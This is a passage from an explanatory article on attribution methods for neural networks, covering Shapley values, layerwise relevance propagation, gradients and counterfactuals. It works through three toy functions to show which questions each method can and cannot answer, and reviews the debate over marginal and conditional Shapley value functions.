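# Attribution methods for neural networks: the questions that Shapley values and layerwise relevance propagation answer, and how to ask others

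## What an attribution is, with three small functions as examples

An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input to a machine-learning model, meant to show how much that input contributed to the model's output in one particular case. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A model trained on medical records estimates one person's probability of diabetes at 0.235. In the attribution, the person's glucose level of 99 has a negative number and their age of 30 has a positive number. According to this attribution, glucose lowered the estimate and age raised it.

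People want such lists because they cannot interpret the more accurate models directly. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so people can understand it from its weights. A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. After a few layers, the individual weights rarely mean anything to a user. Attribution methods, such as Shapley values and layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), take the trained network and return one number per input.

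### The trained network as a function

A network's weights are fixed after training, so *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats the trained model as a function f. It takes a list of numbers x1, x2, …, xd, called features, and returns a single score. The features might be a patient's clinical measurements and the score the evidence for some illness, or they might be the composition of a building material and the score its predicted strength. For an image, the features are the pixels.

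A post-hoc method analyses a model after training without changing it. LRP applied to a trained image classifier is an example. The alternative is a model that people can understand from the start, and *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) gives logistic regression and decision trees as examples.

An explanation can be local, covering the output for one input, or global, covering the model as a whole. Samek and colleagues give a local example from a network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample with a low predicted strength, the low cement content and below-average age lower the prediction, and a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. A global explanation of the same network might be the mixture it predicts to be strongest. Attributions are local, but users often pool them over many cases to explain the model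 globally. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain a hospital model both for individual patients and overall.

Measuring how much a feature contributes to an output requires another output to compare it with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they implicitly compare it with a case in which the cause is absent. They therefore define an attribution relative to a second input, the baseline. Given a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). For an object-recognition network, they use an all-black image as the baseline. A baseline can also be an average. SHAP, the family of methods that apply Shapley values to model predictions, starts from the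 output expected when none of the features are known (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

The definition leaves the meaning of "contribution" open, and it varies between methods. In the diabetes example, SHAP gives age a positive number, while the method that Rawal and colleagues propose gives it a negative number for the same person and model. Both lists of numbers are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. According to Rawal and colleagues, SHAP measures the average change in the output when a feature moves from its mean to its actual value, whereas their method measures how far knowing that value should, on average, shift an observer's guess at the output.

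Many methods satisfy a constraint called completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose an insurance model sets a premium of 900 for one customer and 600 for the baseline customer. Complete attributions then sum to 300, but completeness doesn't determine how that 300 is divided among the input features. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a sanity check on the accounting, and as desirable when people use the score as a quantity, as they do with premiums.

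The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input at one point. For x1 + 2·x2 it is (1, 2) everywhere, since a small rise in x1 raises the output by the same amount and a small rise in x2 raises it by twice as much. For a curved function, the gradient varies from point to point, and it can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x, the only input, from the baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

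A simple fix is to take the gradient at a nearby reference point and multiply it by the distance from that point to the input. A feature then gets a large number only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. Samek and colleagues recommend this for models that are nearly linear around the input. They note that in deep networks the gradient can vary so fast from one input to the next that it resembles noise, and that suitable reference points are hard to find.

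### Where attributions came from and what people use them for

Researchers were already using gradients to explain individual predictions around 2010. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They worked on image classifiers, where a label of "cat" or "no cat" doesn't show where in the picture the evidence lies. They wanted to write the classifier's score as a sum with one term per pixel, positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against, and to show the terms to a human expert as a heatmap. LRP does this by passing the score back through the layers of a trained network while keeping the total constant. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints and acknowledged that different algorithms can satisfy them with different results. They also gave an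 example of a decomposition that adds up correctly but makes little sense.

SHAP followed in 2017. Three earlier methods had borrowed the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee showed that these three methods and three others, including LRP, produce the same type of explanation, a starting value plus one number per feature. They also proved that, given a definition of a missing feature, only the Shapley value satisfies three properties they considered desirable. The six methods also included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around a single input. LIME and SHAP together have more than 100,000 citations, and Rawal and colleagues describe them as the most common explanation methods in practice.

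Developers use attributions to find faults. A network that reads tissue images may have learned to rely on quirks in image quality, and a heatmap can expose this before anyone uses the network for diagnosis. Doctors can use attributions to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation. Auditors use them to examine systems whose workings a company keeps secret, often by studying a model that imitates the system. Scientists increasingly train a model on data about a phenomenon, compute attributions for its predictions and treat the result as a hypothesis about the phenomenon.

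*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a systematic review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, counts 64 studies that report an explanation method, with SHAP the most common. The studies usually rank features over all patients, and few connect the explanation to a specific risk threshold or a treatment decision. *Ten key considerations* describes another intensive-care example, in which researchers used SHAP on a model built from 52,554 patients with *E. coli* infections and found that potassium level was among the most influential predictors. From that ranking alone, a doctor can't tell whether the predicted risk rises when potassium is low, when it is high or in both cases, or at what level the rise begins.

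### Functional form

The doctor doesn't know the functional form, which is the shape of the relation between inputs and output. A relation can be linear, so that each extra unit adds the same amount. It can also have a threshold below which the input has no effect, or be logarithmic, so that each doubling adds the same amount.

A function of several inputs is additive if it is a sum of functions that each take a single input. Those functions can be nonlinear, so x1² + √x2 is additive. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as when a drug helps only patients who also take a second drug. As Friedman and Popescu (2008) explain in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, two features do not interact if their joint effect is additive, meaning that it can be written as F1(x1) + F2(x2).

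Their paper also contains an artificial example, a function of 100 inputs, 92 of which have no effect. Among the other eight, x1, x2 and x3 act only through a product of three terms, x4 and x5 act through an exponential of their difference, x6 has a strongly curved effect of its own, and x7 and x8 have linear effects in opposite directions. Friedman and Popescu chose the coefficients so that all eight have about the same overall influence. A perfect ranking of importance would therefore show eight bars of nearly equal height, without showing how differently the inputs act.

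Psychologists agree that people read unpredictable words more slowly, but they have argued about the shape of the relation. If reading time depends linearly on a word's probability in its context, a fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.25 slows the reader 25 times as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. If it depends on the logarithm of the probability, the two falls slow the reader equally, because each is a halving. To address this dispute, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024) compares neural networks constrained to a linear effect with networks free to learn a curve. Another measure of predictability's importance would not settle the dispute, because both sides already accept that predictability matters.

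### Three functions that agree at two points

The three examples are functions of two inputs, x1 and x2. In each, the input to explain is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Function | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (2, 1) | Output at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: x1 + 2·x2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Product: 2·x1·x2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Minimum: 4·min(x1, x2) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The three functions have the same values at the baseline and at the input, but the last column shows that they differ elsewhere. Raising x1 from 2 to 3 adds 1 to the additive function, adds 2 to the product, and leaves the minimum unchanged.

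In the additive function, one more unit of x1 adds 1 to the output, whatever x2 is. In the product, the effect of x1 scales with x2, so changing x1 makes no difference when x2 is 0. In the minimum, the smaller input determines the output. At (2, 1) the smaller input is x2, so raising x1 has no effect, but if x2 were 3, raising x1 from 2 to 3 would add 4. The product and the minimum both contain an interaction, but of different kinds.

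An ordinary neural network can compute or approximate all three functions. A network with ReLU units computes the minimum exactly, as 4·x1 − 4·ReLU(x1 − x2), and can approximate the product closely over any limited range. A user who has only the trained network, without a formula, could be working with any of the three.

Suppose the user asks for an attribution at (2, 1) and receives two numbers. If the method satisfies completeness, the numbers sum to 4 for all three functions, so the second can be computed from the first. The split of 4 between x1 and x2 is therefore the only evidence of which function the network has learned. If the three functions yield three different splits, a user who knows the candidates in advance can identify the right one. But two functions might yield the same split, and which two may depend on the method, so the splits have to be calculated for each method.

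The user could also have evaluated the network at (3, 1) and read the answer from the last column of the table. This works because the list of candidate functions is short. Without such a list, an output of 5 would not prove the function additive, since x1·x2 + 2·x2 also gives 0, 4 and 5 at the three points and contains an interaction. The user's next step depends on what they want to know.

A post-hoc attribution method does not allow that choice. It applies one fixed summary to every function, much as a mean is the same operation on every dataset. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) starts from this comparison. A targeted question, which asks about one stated property of a function, needs a summary chosen for that function. Shain and Schuler (2024) take this second approach in *A Deep Learning Approach to Analyzing Continuous-Time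 Cognitive Processes*, with networks trained on brain scans and reading times. They change the inputs, record how the output changes, and can plot any property they can phrase as a question about the response to an input. To test whether x1 and x2 interact, one can raise x1 from 2 to 3 twice, once with x2 at 1 and once with x2 at 2, and compare the increases in the output. Both increases are 1 for x1 + 2·x2, but for x1·x2 + 2·x2 they are 1 and 2.

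## Stating the question and finding which method answers it

Before choosing a method, the user should write the question so precisely that two people would agree on what counts as an answer. "Does potassium matter for this patient?" is too vague. One doctor may be asking whether the network uses potassium at all, another whether this patient's level raised the predicted risk, and a third whether treating the potassium would help. It would be better to ask, "With the patient's other measurements unchanged, does the predicted risk rise by more than two percentage points when potassium goes from 4 to 6 millimoles per litre?" This version specifies the output, the feature that varies, what stays fixed and the result that would count as yes.

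Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, imagine an email user, Alice, whose spam filter has flagged a message. Even her simplest question, why the filter flagged it, can mean several things. She may want a rule that would have predicted the result in advance, such as one about the sender's domain. She may instead want a small edit that would have let the message through, or an account of how the training data led to such a filter. Renftle and colleagues list seven questions that Alice might ask and argue that explanation algorithms address only one of them, how the filter tells spam from other mail. Even for that question, an algorithm can at most provide a simpler function, in terms Alice understands, that approximates the filter.

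### When a statistic has an interpretation

Bordt and colleagues use their comparison with statistics to develop a test for explanations. They define a statistic of a function as a rule that takes a function f, a distribution of inputs and a particular input x, and returns a list of numbers. SHAP, LRP and the gradient all fit this definition, and so do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness. A statistic is useful only if it also has what they call an interpretation, which means that it formalizes an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear.

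They give counterfactual explanations and anchors as examples that pass. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the model labels differently, and it answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" An anchor is a rule about a few features that almost guarantees the model's label, whatever the other features are. For example, having missed two payments this year might be an anchor for a loan model that rejects nearly everyone who has done so. Their limits are also clear. One applicant's counterfactual doesn't show what another applicant would need to change, and an anchor covers only the inputs that satisfy its rule.

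The three example functions, x1 + 2·x2, 2·x1·x2 and 4·min(x1, x2), show that a clear answer can be narrow. All three output 4 at (2, 1). Suppose a model approves a case when the output is above 3, and measure a change by adding up how far each input moves. The counterfactual, the smallest change that leads to rejection, is to lower x2 by 0.5 for the additive function and by 0.25 for both the product and the minimum. It is exactly right in each case, but it is the same for the product and the minimum. The gradient distinguishes them, because it is (2, 4) for the product and (0, 4) for the minimum.

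Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions fail the test because the methods disagree. They are all supposed to show which features are important for a prediction, but they give very different answers for the same prediction, so they can't all be formalizing the same concept. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, which several mathematicians defined independently. Their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think they captured the concept.

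However, attribution methods may diverge because they measure different things, as in the diabetes example, so divergence doesn't prove that they are all meaningless. Each could answer a different question, as long as the user knows which.

Bordt and colleagues accept in principle that one can also defend a formalization by listing the properties any formalization should have and proving that only one candidate has them. Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values this way, but their uniqueness proof depends on how one defines a missing feature, and there are several definitions.

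When a statistic has no clear interpretation, users tend to supply their own. Bordt and colleagues give examples from the literature, such as the belief that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant, or that a model is fair if a protected attribute has zero attribution. They argue that someone who wants to know whether a model is fair should compute a fairness measure, since such measures already exist.

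They extend the argument to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers in this field generally start from one fixed function and look for a statistic that gives insight into it, whereas a post-hoc method fixes the statistic in advance. They might, for example, train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. After choosing a statistic, they still have to show which concrete question it answers.

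### From question to method

Alexander Binder, one of the inventors of LRP, also thinks that the definition of an explanation depends on the question. He writes in *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps* (2022) that "no method rules them all." The table matches common questions to methods.

| Question | Suitable method | Does an off-the-shelf attribution answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is each feature's share of the difference between this output and the baseline output? | Shapley values or another complete attribution | Yes, once the user has fixed the baseline and the rule for dividing the difference |
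| How fast does the output change if a feature moves slightly? | Gradient | The gradient does, but Shapley values and LRP generally don't |
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Search for a counterfactual | No |
| What shape is a feature's effect? | Response curve, which plots the output against that feature | Not for a single case, though a plot of attributions over many cases can suggest a shape |
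| Does one feature's effect depend on another feature? | Change one feature at two values of the other and compare the effects | No, because the method divides any joint effect among the individual features |
| Is there a level at which the effect begins? | Closely spaced evaluations around the suspected level | No |
| What does the network compute internally? | Probes and experiments on internal units | No. LRP also scores internal units, but a score doesn't show what a unit computes |

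If a method doesn't answer the question, more computing time won't help, because the number would still measure something else. Impossibility theorems show that common kinds of attribution can't settle some questions in general.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

All the questions in the table are about the model, but users often care more about the patients or customers the data describes. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. An auditor may want to know how the model reacts to a combination of features that never occurs in reality. A scientist has no interest in that reaction, because it corresponds to nothing in the phenomenon.

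The distinction affects how to compute an attribution. A Shapley value requires a value function, which gives the model's output when only some of the features are known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions. The interventional version keeps the known features at their actual values and draws the others from the data as if unrelated to the known ones. The conditional version averages the output over cases that share the known values, so a known feature also carries information about the unknown ones.

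Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the features to explain, the interventional version gave it zero, as expected for a feature that wasn't an input. The conditional version gave it credit because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

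They argue that each version is right for some purposes. In a test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, which picks out features that the model uses. In another test, they simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of the effects of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A bank's customer who wants a different decision therefore needs the interventional version, while a biologist looking for genes to test may prefer the conditional one.

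Researchers often treat an answer about the model as an answer about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that use SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% read the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One of these papers used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer.

Wang and colleagues tested how far such readings can be trusted by simulating data with known relationships. The explanations often got the direction and ranking of effects right on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Among properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features, so Wang and colleagues suggest training several and checking whether their attributions agree.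 They recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

Freiesleben and colleagues show how to start from a question about the world. In their example, the question is what mathematics grade to expect from a student in a Portuguese school who has a given grade in Portuguese. This is E[Y | Xp], where Y is the mathematics grade and Xp is the Portuguese grade. The next step is to check that a perfect predictor could answer the question. It could if we also knew the distribution of the other features among students with each Portuguese grade, because we could then average its predictions over those students.

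Applied to a trained network, this procedure gives a curve in which mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale. Few students fall outside that range, and the confidence intervals there are wide. The curve describes an association, so it can't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades.

### Explanations for people and for decisions

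Other researchers start from the person who receives the explanation. According to Bordt and colleagues, the main alternative to their position is that a model's explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own behaviour. On this view, a doctor could come to trust or work with a model much as they would a colleague. A related human-centred school wants designers to fit explanations to users. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) argue that users' needs should drive the choice of technique. *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* (2025) proposes that an explanation should cover both why a system decides as it does and how that is relevant to the user.

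Bordt and colleagues reply that the resemblance to human explanations is superficial and that no single statistic is likely to capture a concept as broad as trust. They expect most explanations to be useful mainly to experts, because even trained scientists misread p-values. However, both sides start with questions. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), from the human-centred side, begins by collecting them from users.

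*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by the decisions it improves. Its example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. An ideal decision-maker who knows only how common the disease is makes the same choice for every patient. One who also sees each patient's data orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5. The difference between their average scores is the most that anyone could gain from the data, with or without an explanation. Guo and colleagues use hospital records and X-rays to estimate this difference at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the data.

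They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction. An attribution is computed from the features and the prediction, so it can't contain more information about the patient than they do. It can help only people who don't extract all of that information themselves, and whether it does has to be measured in experiments. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

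In a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, heatmaps from LIME raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with overlapping confidence intervals. An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions without describing the model correctly, so measuring that improvement can't replace checking what the explanation means.

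Hullman also presented the argument in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, where some readers objected that better decisions are not the only purpose of an explanation. One imagined an AI counsellor that accurately predicts that a student would regret majoring in physics. If the reason is that the department mistreats women, some students might enrol out of indignation, and the explanation would still be worth giving. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the formal decision problem leaves out something people value.

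Questions about functional form fit the decision framework well. The unknown fact might be whether an effect is linear or has a threshold, and the decision is which of the two to report. An attribution is then worth computing if it makes us more likely to report the right one.

### What to fix before computing an attribution

Even when the question is about shares of a difference, an attribution has no defined meaning until the user has made several choices. The first is which output to explain. Many classifiers compute a score and then convert it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose the score is x1 + 2·x2. When x2 is 0, raising x1 from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. When x2 is 1, the same change raises it from 0.88 to 0.98, although the score rises by 2 both times. The inputs interact in their effect on the probability but not on the score, so an attribution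 for one output doesn't carry over to the other.

The baseline matters as much. The product 2·x1·x2 is 4 at (2, 1) and 0 at both (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the baseline is (2, 0), the input differs only in x2, so Shapley values assign the whole 4 to x2, whereas if the baseline is (0, 1), they assign it all to x1.

The remaining choices depend on the method. Shapley values need a value function, and the BMI example shows how much that choice can matter. LRP needs a rule for dividing each unit's score among the units that feed into it. Methods that average gradients need a path from the baseline to the input, and LIME needs a distribution of altered inputs around the case.

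Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a proposed ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Three items define the question: the model and output, the features and how the study displays them, and the baseline. Four define the method: the value function or distribution of altered inputs, the path or sampling scheme, the method's mathematical properties, and the approximation error. The last three cover evidence: a check that the attribution changes when the model's weights are randomized or its training labels shuffled, measures of accuracy and stability, and the known failures that might apply.

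A completed checklist can be short. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, a model uses 14 columns of data to predict the probability that a borrower will default. The checklist specifies interventional Shapley values, 1,000 reference cases from the training data and an exact algorithm. It also records a correlation of 0.71 between income and the ratio of debt to income, which means the method may have evaluated the model on unrealistic borrowers. Even with every entry filled in, an attribution of 0.05 for income would not mean that one more unit of income raises the predicted probability by 0.05. Sarpong and Commey list that reading among the common errors in published work.

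## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

Shapley values give each feature a share of the difference between a model's output when all feature values are known and its output when none are. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for cooperative games, and researchers apply them to a model by treating its features as the players and its output as the payoff. A coalition is a set of features whose values are known, and the value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. The difference to be divided is therefore f(x) − v(∅), where f(x) is the model's ordinary output.

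### The formula and its axioms

Suppose the features become known one at a time. Each one changes v when its turn comes, and the size of the change usually depends on which features came before it. A feature's Shapley value is this change averaged over all possible orders. For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, the change in v when i joins S. The first bracket is a weight, where |S| is the number of features in S and n! is the number of ways to arrange n things in order. The weight equals the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, there are six possible orders. Feature 1 comes first in two, after only feature 2 in one, after only feature 3 in one,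 and last in two, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known.

The formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency, also called completeness, requires the values to sum to f(x) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal values for two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for any feature that never changes v. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

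Linearity is the hardest of the four to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that without it, one could give the dummies zero and divide the difference equally among the other features. For x1 + 3·x2 at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), equal division gives each feature 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 and 3, the amounts that the two terms add. Linearity forces this result because the model x1 has Shapley values (2, 0), the model 3·x2 has (0, 3), and the values for a sum of models must be the sum of their values. The axiom makes sense for a model that is a sum, but Kumar and colleagues see no comparable reason to want it for other models.

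Symmetry is also necessary for uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee treated it as redundant in their proof, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. The model is x1·x2·x3, every input is 1, and nearly every value in the reference cases is 0. A method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes gives almost all the credit to the third feature. This method satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three properties, but its attributions differ from the Shapley values, which are equal for all three features.

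### The three example functions

The input to explain is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0) for three functions: the additive function x1 + 2·x2, the product 2·x1·x2 and the minimum 4·min(x1, x2). The value v(S) of a coalition S is the function's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Two features form four coalitions, including the empty one, so each function needs four evaluations.

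| Known features | Point evaluated | Additive | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley values** | | **(2, 2)** | **(2, 2)** | **(2, 2)** |

In the additive function, each feature adds 2 whether it comes first or second. In the other two functions, whichever feature comes first adds nothing and the second adds 4, so each feature averages 2. All three functions get the attribution (2, 2), so a user who sees only the attribution can't tell which function the network has learned.

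The attribution also doesn't show how the output responds to small changes. In the minimum example, x1 has a Shapley value of 2, but raising or lowering it slightly from 2 has no effect. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. Someone who wants a higher output might conclude that they should raise x further, but the function peaks at x = 1, so any change lowers the output.

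### Three ways to treat an unknown feature

A trained network needs a number for every input, so v must specify what values replace the unknown ones. The simplest choice is a single baseline, as in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms about the model itself. Besides the usual axioms, the list requires that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution. It also requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature does not reduce its attribution.

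A single baseline can hide part of the input, because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) found that a baseline of zeros led to low attributions for dark regions in an image classifier. When they used 1,000 random baselines, dark parts of the objects received attributions too.

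The interventional value function, also called marginal, uses many baselines, filling in the unknown features from a set of reference cases. Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove that the resulting Shapley values are the average of the single-baseline values over the reference cases. For the product 2·x1·x2 at (2, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives (2, 2) and the baseline (2, 0) gives (0, 4), so a reference set of these two cases gives (1, 3).

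A feature's Shapley value depends on the reference set with which the prediction is compared. Chen, Lundberg and Lee trained a network to predict death within 15 years and explained its prediction for a 67-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of his high predicted risk. When he was compared with other men over 60, they no longer mattered, and his risk was not necessarily a cause for concern.

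The conditional value function uses only cases that share the known feature values. It equals the marginal value function if the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are.

An extreme case shows the difference. The model is f = x1, and in the data x2 always equals x1, with both equal to 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
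|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The versions differ only when x2 alone is known. The marginal version still draws x1 from all cases, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version uses only cases where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of them.

The marginal values show how the output responds when someone sets the inputs, and setting x2 has no effect. The conditional values show how much an observer learns about the output from each feature's value. An observer who knows the data distribution learns as much from x2 as from x1, and once they know one, the other adds no information about the output.

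### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for the marginal version. The model ignores x2, so they consider any credit for x2 a mistake. Their general argument treats the numbers fed into the model as causes of its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. Setting one input by hand leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so the correct average is the marginal one. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is correct and that bringing it closer to the definition makes it worse.

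Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. The conditional version satisfies the dummy and linearity axioms for v, but it can violate both for the model f, which is what users care about. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave the other seven nonzero attributions too. They also found that the conditional attributions depend heavily on how often values recur in the data. If no other case shares any of the patient's exact values, knowing any one feature singles out the patient. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference, and since every feature comes first equally often, all of them get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Grouping similar values avoids it, but the attributions then depend on how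 similar values must be to be grouped.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. In the example with x2 = x1, it uses the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. A network trained on such data could equally have learned x2 or (x1 + x2)/2, since both fit the data perfectly. The marginal attributions would then be (0, 0.5) or (0.25, 0.25), so they depend on behaviour that the training data did not determine. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration that this weakness can be exploited. It used models built to discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the attributions made the models look fair.

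A conditional attribution can also help an auditor because it credits features that the model doesn't use. A lender's model might ignore race but rely on postcode as a substitute, and a conditional attribution can credit race because it predicts postcode. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal version can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

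Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", since the conditional version has its own problem with redundant features. Suppose a model outputs x1·x2, and the two features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At (1, 1), each feature has a conditional Shapley value of 0.375. Adding an exact copy of x2 to the list of features changes no predictions, but it raises the value for x1 to about 0.417 and gives x2 and its copy about 0.167 each. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list the copy would therefore also report different influences for x1.

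One proposed remedy counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so a copy made from x2 gets zero. The remedy drops symmetry and requires causal knowledge that users may not have.

The dispute remains open in 2026. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. The marginal version is better for questions about the function a network computes, because the conditional version mixes that function with patterns in the data. Users should still check how far its artificial inputs lie from real cases.

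### Computing and estimating the values

With d features there are 2^d coalitions, so 20 features give 1,048,576. The marginal version also averages over reference cases, so an exact calculation for 20 features and 100 reference cases needs about 100 million evaluations of the network. Fast exact algorithms exist for decision trees and some other models, but users of neural networks usually estimate the values instead.

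One estimator draws random orders of the features and averages the marginal contributions. Another, KernelSHAP, fits a regression that approximates v(S) as v(∅) plus one number for each feature in S, constrained to match the full output when S contains every feature. A coalition of size s gets the weight 1/(s · (d − s) · C(d, s)), where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size, so very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every coalition, but KernelSHAP saves time by using a sample.

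The regression also shows that Shapley values alone don't reveal whether features interact. The coefficients (2, 2) fit all four evaluations of the additive function perfectly. They are also the best fit for the product and the minimum, but there they predict 2 when only one feature is known, although the true output is 0. These errors, which are evidence of an interaction, don't appear in the coefficients.

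Many estimators pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. They prove that Shapley values depend only on differences between the outputs for a coalition and for its complement. With two features, the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ · [ v({1, 2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ · [ v({1}) − v({2}) ]

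For all three example functions, the first difference is 4 and the second is 0, even though x1 and x2 each give 2 alone in the additive function and 0 alone in the other two.

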